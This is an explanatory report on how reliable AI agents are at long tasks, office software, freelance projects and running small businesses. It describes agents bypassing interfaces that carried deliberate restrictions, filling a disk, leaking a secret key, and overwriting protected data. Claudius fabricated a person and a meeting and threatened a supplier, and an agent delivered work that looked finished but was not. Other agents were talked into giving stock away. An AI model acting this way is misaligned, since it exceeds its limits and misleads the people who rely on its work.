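If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is closer to the measured 27 minutes than the constant-rate prediction, but still too long. An exact match would need a *k* of about 0.48, between the values for agents and people, yet Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. Ord was puzzled by this and suggests that there may be too little data on any single model.

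A falling risk of failure could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they settle into a task, or that tasks differ in difficulty for reasons other than length. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, and Ord's original model holds for both, with a half-life of 1 hour for one kind and 20 hours for the other. Across all tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is 3 hours and 14 minutes, and its 80% horizon is only 41 minutes, or 0.21 times as long. Most failures on short tasks come from the hard kind and most successes on long tasks come from the easy kind, so the overall risk falls even though no single attempt gets safer as it continues.

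Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can differ in how hard they are for an AI agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks were equally hard for GPT-5, it would rarely succeed every time on some and fail every time on others.

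OpenAI's internal figures on real work by its researchers provide another test of the constant-failure-rate model. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the rate should have fallen from 46% to about 21%. The March figures also fell more slowly than the model predicts, from 23% to 13% rather than to 5%.

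OpenAI also breaks down success by the kind of work. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Knowing the kind of work therefore helps a lot in predicting whether an agent will finish a job, perhaps more than knowing the job's length.

### Recovering from mistakes

The step-by-step arithmetic assumes that any error is fatal, which is often untrue. A programmer who mistypes a function's name gets an error message and corrects it. If an agent makes an error with probability *e* on each step, and catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors in time, its effective failure rate per step is

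$$e(1-r)$$

An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them has an effective failure rate of 0.1% per step. Its chance of finishing a 100-step task is 90%, compared with 37% if it repaired none. Kwa and colleagues credited the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

To recover from an error, an agent has to notice it while it can still be fixed. That is fairly easy in software, because a program usually either runs or doesn't. An agent dealing with a late delivery of wheel hubs can rewrite a letter before sending it, but once it has ordered 250 hubs from another supplier, it needs that supplier's agreement to cancel. If it then forgets to reduce the original order, no error message appears. The same agent might therefore recover from nearly all its errors in a programming task but few of them in a purchasing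 department, where a 100-step task would be much harder to finish.

The best evidence that agents can now complete a long chain of steps comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It uses a simulated computer network in which an agent must complete 32 steps. In April 2026, the best agent completed 3 of 10 runs, and in May the best result was 6 of 10.

If the steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Doubling the number of completed runs would mean cutting failures per step by more than half. Ten runs are too few to establish that improvement, since two equally good agents could easily differ by three successes. They are enough to show that errors don't always stop an agent before it completes 32 steps. But the agents had a fixed goal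 and a clear way to tell when they had reached it.

### Succeeding every time

Someone who hands over a recurring job needs the agent to succeed this week, next week and the week after. A stricter measure for this purpose is success on all of *k* repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$p^k$$

An agent with a 90% success rate would complete eight attempts without a failure only 43% of the time. Developers sometimes report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which for the same agent over eight attempts is more than 99.99%. That measure suits a mathematician looking for one valid proof, but not an accountant who needs to pay all eight invoices correctly.

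Attempts at the same task are seldom independent, although the 43% was calculated as if they were. Nguyen and Fithian grouped METR's data into sets of repeated runs by one agent on one task. If success depended only on the agent and the length of the task, about 60% of these sets should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

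The all-of-eight rate can therefore be much higher than the formula suggests. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts across a set of tasks. If it has the same 90% chance on every task, it will succeed in all eight attempts on 43% of the tasks. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, that figure rises to 90%. Real agents fall between these two extremes.

This consistency helps a company that can find out which jobs the agent handles well, but it also makes running the agent again less likely to fix a failure. METR's repeated runs start from identical conditions, whereas next week's late order will involve a different contract and supplier, so an agent that has always succeeded at one version of a job may still fail at the next.

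Reliability studies from 2026 agree that agents that do well on parts of a task do not reliably complete the whole. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures covering 19 benchmarks, reached this conclusion. It also found that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer and that a more elaborate harness does not consistently help. Some of the papers date from 2023, so the review is better evidence of a recurring pattern than of how often current agents fail. A constant failure rate would also make the success rate decline nonlinearly, so the compounding alone doesn't show that agents get worse as they go.

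The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% success rate in METR's headline measure is a low bar, and that a chart based on it doesn't address reliable performance at all. He is right that a company wouldn't employ a buyer who got half the orders wrong. But a 50% success rate can still be useful when the work is easy to check, as code often is, because a person can discard the failures.

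METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are similar to each other. The 99% horizon would then grow just as fast, but from a far lower, unknown starting point. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, Ord's original model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, and a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives 15 seconds. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, yet gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. There isn't enough evidence to choose between the curves at the reliability that much ordinary work requires.

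### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences. A program can score every task. None involves dealing with another autonomous agent, few require care with a limited resource, and very few have penalties for mistakes. The order for wheel hubs differs in all these ways, since it involves a supplier with its own interests, a £5,000 spending limit and purchases that bind the company. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

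METR agrees that the differences matter. It reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and that their performance fell substantially in later work when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to colleagues. The Remote Labor Index applies that kind of judgement to entire freelance projects, measuring whether an AI's work is as good as a paid professional's.

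The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. Somebody who already knew the project might finish much sooner. Horizons also vary with the type of work. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Task length may not be the right way to measure AI ability in some fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to tasks such as driving and using a computer, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, human time was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded on questions about videos.

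In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam tries to measure the gap between METR's tasks and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. METR-style estimates for current models are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, or roughly six to nine hours.

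This is serious evidence because people needed these tasks done. A rough check also supports the OpenAI figure. OpenAI's October results imply that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.6. Extending that trend to an 80% success rate gives a task length of about 17 minutes.

The size of the gap is less certain. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which would reduce his gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. The six to nine hours come from projections based on general capability scores, not from METR's measurements of those models. When success falls this slowly with length, small errors in the success rate also change the 80% horizon a lot. If doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.6, raising the success rate on 16-minute tasks from 80% to 86% doubles the horizon.

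Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. But agents have improved considerably at real research work. Their success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, though they still fail more than half of those tasks.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well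 than people did. A person can score an argument in far less than 16 hours, so that task's length is unlikely to be what made it hard.

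## Can AI agents use ordinary software and deliver work a client would accept?

Many jobs require using programs such as spreadsheets, email or a company's ordering portal. A *computer-use agent* operates these programs through the screen. It receives a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and then receives another screenshot.

Agents now do about as well as people on short tasks in ordinary software. The best-known test, OSWorld, has 369 tasks on a real desktop, and a person typically finishes one in about two minutes. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of the tasks in a corrected version, compared with 72.4% for people, according to Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop*. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5%. But most office jobs take longer than twominutes, and an agent can solve about 15% of the OSWorld tasks by typing commands, without using the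 screen.

### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. An agent might have to file an expense claim, edit a video or rebuild a machine part from an engineering drawing. Three-quarters involve at least two programs or websites.

The researchers built their own versions of 31 web services, including an email inbox, a bank and a team chat, so they could control what each contained and check what the agent did. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, information is missing, and the agent has to ask a simulated user, another AI model that knows only certain facts. Two people completed each task before the researchers accepted it. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not how often an ordinary office worker would get every detail right.

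When the agent stops, a program compares the state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, averaging about 27 per task. An AI model judges the few things that a program can't, such as whether an email suits its purpose, and these account for 11.5% of the total score. In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, passed every checkpoint on 20.6% of the tasks and cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 did so on 13.0% and cost about $26 per task.

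In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. It would be easy to conclude that agents had gone from finishing a fifth of the tasks to finishing nearly three-quarters of them in three months, but the two numbers measure different things. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the available points that an agent earns on task *i*, and there are *N* tasks, then

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{full completion} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i = 1}{N}$$

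An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full completion rate of zero. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and a full completion rate of 20.6%.

Even the scores of 54.8% and 72.6% are not directly comparable, because Astra's comes from a later release of the benchmark, with changed tasks and grading, and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic has also published results on tasks it modified itself, so *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists those results separately.

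| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | June release |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release |
| Claude Opus 5 | not in OpenAI's table | 70.2% | August release, offline tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | not in OpenAI's table | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.8% | 80.7% | Anthropic's modified version |
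| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.7% | 81.8% | Anthropic's modified version |

Only models tested on the same version can be soundly compared. For example, Astra is slightly ahead of Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 is somewhat ahead of Fable 5.1. Agents have almost certainly improved since June, but the table doesn't show by how much. Steel.dev, which tracks published results and warns against mixing releases, lists 32.0% as the best full completion rate, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

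Another benchmark gives some idea of how far apart Astra's two scores might be. On *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests how computer-use agents handle conflicts between agents, Astra averaged 66.8% but fully passed only 28.7% of the tasks.

Which measure matters more depends on the work. A half-edited video may save someone an afternoon, but the finance department returns an expense claim with one wrong account code, and the person who delegated it has to find the error.

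### How an agent fails a purchasing task

One OSWorld 2.0 task resembles sorting out the late wheel hubs. The agent has to record approved purchases in a spreadsheet, following rules sent through the company's chat. While it is reading one request, a new message overrides an earlier rule. A later correction changes the budget and the supplier rules.

GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the spreadsheet file instead of opening it as a person would, and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval from a colleague. Both models can read a chat message and fill in a row, but they failed because they kept working from an earlier version of the instructions.

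This was typical of the failures the researchers examined. Agents lost track of stated requirements, overlooked information that arrived late, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. Recovering from mistakes made up less than 7% of every model's activity. The researchers conclude that basic control of the screen is no longer the main obstacle, but that may overstate the agents' abilities. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and found that misplaced clicks were still an important cause of failure.

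Agents did worse on longer tasks, as METR's work on time horizons would suggest. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But short tasks weren't reliably easy. Only nine of the 108 tasks take a skilled person less than half an hour. Judging by average partial scores, the agents found one of these easy and four hard. In a hotel-booking task, for instance, an advertisement drifts across the screen, and its close button has moved by the time the agent has studied the screenshot and clicked.

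Some agents also caused damage that the score didn't include. One noticed that the computer had only 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk. Another published a programming project with a secret access key still in it. In about a third of their runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface users see. This can be efficient, but it can also get around a deliberate restriction.

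### Unfamiliar software

Agents do even worse in programs they probably saw less often in training. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin et al., 2026) introduced GauntletBench, which has 20 tasks in each of five web applications: a video editor, a 3D modelling tool, a circuit designer, a flight analyser and a program for building automated workflows. In June 2026, the best agent succeeded on 19.1% of the 100 tasks, while non-experts succeeded on more than 80%.

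A lack of specialist knowledge doesn't explain the agents' failures on GauntletBench, because people without that knowledge could do most of the tasks. The researchers chose tasks that depend on following events over time, reading diagrams and reasoning about three-dimensional shapes, all of which they thought other benchmarks neglected. They expected agents to be weak in these areas, so the 19.1% is not an estimate for office software in general. *Workflow-GYM*, which covers 300 long tasks in more than 50 specialist programs, reports success rates of around 30% for the strongest models.

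### The Remote Labor Index

All these benchmarks check whether the computer ends up in the right state, but a client who commissions a logo or a floor plan wants to know whether the work is good enough to pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio editing, data analysis and web games.

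For each project, the researchers obtained the brief, the professional's starting files, and the finished work. The projects took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours. In total, they represent more than 6,000 hours of work, worth about $144,000.

An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three trained evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide by majority vote. The agent succeeds only if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes but abandoned them because a design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish.

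The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each approved a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every piece of work that the evaluators had marked as a success, which is a more useful check than the agreement rate.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The reasons for rejection were often basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one picture to the next. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and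 code for interactive charts.

By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the best rate to 4.2%. In July, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation finished. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Fable 5 also leads the leaderboard at Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which doesn't yet include Astra, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

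The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects larger budgets and a changed harness as well as better models. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. The later tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. They also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The higher figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use an agent today, since they would care about how the model and harness perform together, but it doesn't show how much the models alone improved.

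The remaining failures are also less obvious than the early ones. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone. Fable 5's version looks far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image-generated picture of the finished room, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work and discovered the problem when the builder needed the model.

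Fakes like this also mislead AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted its threshold until it approved about as much of the older models' work as people had. The judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. Checking a 3D model requires opening it in the right program and inspecting it from several sides, so an agent that is bad at using such programs will also be bad at checking work done in them. This also matters for companies that might hope to save money by having one agent inspect another's work.

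### GDPval

OpenAI's own test of professional work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), gives much more favourable results. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the AI's is better, as good or worse.

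In 2025, the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat a professional in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professional in 83%, according to Digitalic. OpenAI didn't include GDPval in its table of results for Astra.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval, but the same model's best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%.

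Project length is probably not the main reason for the difference between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results, although GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and Remote Labor Index projects take almost 29. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index does not fall as projects get longer, and may rise slightly. Agents can finish some programming or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or testing a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

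The kind of work matters more. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which a language model can produce largely by writing text or code. The index has far more 3D models, technical drawings, video and audio. To get these right, an agent has to use specialist software and then look at or listen to the result. In the purchasing department, the letter to the supplier is like a GDPval task, while a drawing of a replacement hub would be more like an index project.

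The two benchmarks also differ in their inputs. Professionals prepared GDPval's instructions and reference files for the test, so each task comes with its context. The index uses each job's original brief and files, which for one floor-plan project include a scanned property plan and 11 other files. The index's researchers made sure that every brief contained enough information to complete the project, so neither benchmark requires an agent to discover what the client forgot to mention.

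Finally, the scores measure different things. GDPval records which of two pieces of work an expert prefers, and an equally good second professional should match or beat the first in at least half of the comparisons. So 83% means that experts usually like the AI's work at least as much as the professional's, not that the model can do 83% of the job. The index also requires that a client would accept the work, and its evaluators know which version came from the professional, which could make them harsher on the other one. No one has published how often a second freelancer would pass, so 100% may not be the right standard for an agent.

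Together, the results suggest that AI can produce a good report or spreadsheet from complete instructions, but usually fails to deliver a finished project that involves several kinds of media and specialist tools.

### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. The researchers left out physical work such as local photography, work whose results take months to appear, and anything that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team. They acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the work they excluded. Sorting out the late wheel hubs would not qualify, because so much of the job is dealing with a supplier and a manager.

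*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched more than 72,000 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in a US government database. It found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming, while most employment and wages are in other fields. OSWorld 2.0 covers a broader range of work than most benchmarks, but document preparation, software and databases, and financial and operational analysis still make up well over half of its estimated economic value.

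There is very little evidence either way on whether agents can do the missing jobs, such as running a school office or supervising a building site.

### Evidence from workplaces

Studies of people who use AI in their jobs avoid some of these limits because the work has not been simplified for a test. Most of the good studies are of programmers, whose output is easy to count.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports an experiment METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for about five years on average, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

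Random assignment makes this strong evidence that AI slowed these developers down on these tasks, but it doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general. People who know a project thoroughly have less to gain from help, and the tools dated from early 2025. The developers' mistaken impression may be the more lasting result, since many companies rely on surveys in which employees estimate how much time AI saves them.

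METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and published its results in February 2026. Developers from the original study appeared about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. By then, many developers kept certain tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, the experiment underestimated its benefit. METR considered the data unreliable and decided to change the study's design.

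In another study, METR examined whether code that passes its tests is good enough to use. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that the benchmark counted as correct, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human code that the projects had accepted. Some of the AI's code didn't solve the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some was too badly written to keep.

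The agents in that study dated from 2024 and 2025, and they could not respond to reviewers' comments as a human programmer would. A reviewer who says "this works, but use our existing function" might get an acceptable version ten minutes later. The study therefore shows that a test score overstates how much finished work an agent delivers on its first attempt, but not that half of the work is useless.

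In a larger and more recent study, He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that 802 developers were submitting pull requests at 2.09 times their baseline rate. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting. The increase in pull requests doesn't show whether the changes were useful, whether developers split their work into smaller pieces, or how much extra time colleagues spent on reviews. Any estimate of how much of the increase AI caused also depends on how well the baseline represents what the developers would have done without AI.

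Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Before a release, somebody has to decide what to build, review the code, test it with the rest of the program and take responsibility for publishing it. If these steps still depend on people, they will limit how much software comes out, however quickly an agent writes the code. The increase in releases is still considerable, but downloads did not grow to match it, so the extra software may not have been of much use.

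In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that clients were changing which freelance services they asked for, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This shows that clients still pay people for work in which AI plays a part, but not whether an agent could have done that work alone, because clients may hire a person for many reasons, including having someone to contact if there is a problem with the files.

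## What happens when an AI agent runs a business or a project for weeks?

An agent that runs a business has to deal with the results of its earlier decisions, such as a price it set too low or a discount it promised a customer, whereas a benchmark task ends when the agent submits its work. Much of the detailed evidence on this comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. It puts AI agents in charge of small businesses and publishes what goes wrong.

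### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero.

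Andon Labs' staff did all the physical work, such as stocking the shelves, for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't send real email. This phase therefore tested the agent's decisions, but not its ability to deal with a real supplier.

Claudius did some of the job well. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products, and it refused requests for harmful substances. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sell for $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Its biggest loss came from tungsten cubes. One employee asked for one as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius bought a lot of them and priced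 them below cost.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It could explain what was wrong with the policy when someone raised it, but this had no lasting effect on how it ran the shop.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes,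 and Claudius sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded a meeting with that team that never took place, used it to explain its behavior as an April Fool's joke, and went back to selling snacks.

Nobody had planned this, and Anthropic doesn't know what set it off or why it stopped. The company notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack when it had been told it was using email. The episode shows that an agent can write a false statement into its own notes and then rely on it, though a single case with an old model can't show how common such confusion is.

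Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, though it thought better instructions and tools would fix many of the problems. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* found that the company's agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and judgement, and that none had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team". One agent sold customers store credit at its discounted happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from them at a very high interest rate.

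### The second phase

Later in 2025, Claudius got newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and better tools, which Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) lists. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could check suppliers' websites in a browser, keep customer records and take payment before placing an order. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person saw every purchase first.

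The business improved, expanded to New York and London, and had few loss-making weeks by the end of the phase. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a simple rule that Claudius had to look up both the price and the delivery date of a new product before quoting either. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was less useful. After it arrived, Claudius offered about 80% fewer discounts and gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive. Both agents used the same underlying model, so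 they had much the same weaknesses.

The improvement was also partly due to the customers. Anthropic's staff had spent months trying to talk Claudius into bad deals, and by then many of them were bored of trying. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). According to Futurism, the agent had started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

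People also stepped in at Anthropic when the agents were about to do something unwise or illegal. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claude might well have described that law correctly if asked, but neither agent checked whether the contract was legal.

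### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco. The company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to run the business, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude models, chose the stock, prices and opening hours. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna also held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and told one applicant who asked to see its face that it was an AI and had none.

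By September, a little over $60,000 of the money was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue and its fees for the AI model over five months at about $20,000 each. A human manager in San Francisco would probably cost more than the model's $4,000 a month, though, so the fees look high mainly because sales were so low.

The shop's true loss is probably larger than $40,000. If its balance fell by $40,000 while it took in $20,000, it spent about $60,000. Five months' rent and the model fees come to $57,500. That would leave $2,500 for all the stock and wages, so Andon Labs must be paying some of these costs separately.

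Visitors could see some of the reasons for the poor sales. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report from April that ran in The Star, described many candles, no sign outside and no price tags. In September, a reporter from SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell him a can of Olipop soda, so he had to order it from Luna by phone. Luna apparently misheard him and replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

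Luna failed to make a profit, which was the one thing it was told to do. We can't tell from the figures how much worse it is than a person, because many new shops lose money in their first months and nobody gave a human manager the same premises and budget.

The shop's first dismissal suggests that people still take part in decisions, although Petersson told Fortune (2026) that these businesses have no human "decision-makers". One employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and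 carried it out.

The lab also had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law, according to etailment. The employees are protected because Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. One of them, Felix Carson, called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. But he also told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that was actually an electrical cover built into the floor.

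Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs in the first week, although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff warned that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the model's fees equalled or exceeded the café's takings.

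By then the café had almost no food. Over the summer, Mona had stopped ordering fresh food because staff were throwing away unsold pastries. The Vietnamese news site Kenh14 reported in *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) that the only thing left to eat was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, and that groups of office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left.

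Mona had solved the wrong problem. Ordering no pastries does reduce waste to zero, but a café that wants to make money should expect to throw some away. If a bun costs *c* and sells for *p*, and an unsold bun is worthless, it pays to order one more as long as

$$\Pr(\text{it sells}) > \frac{c}{p}$$

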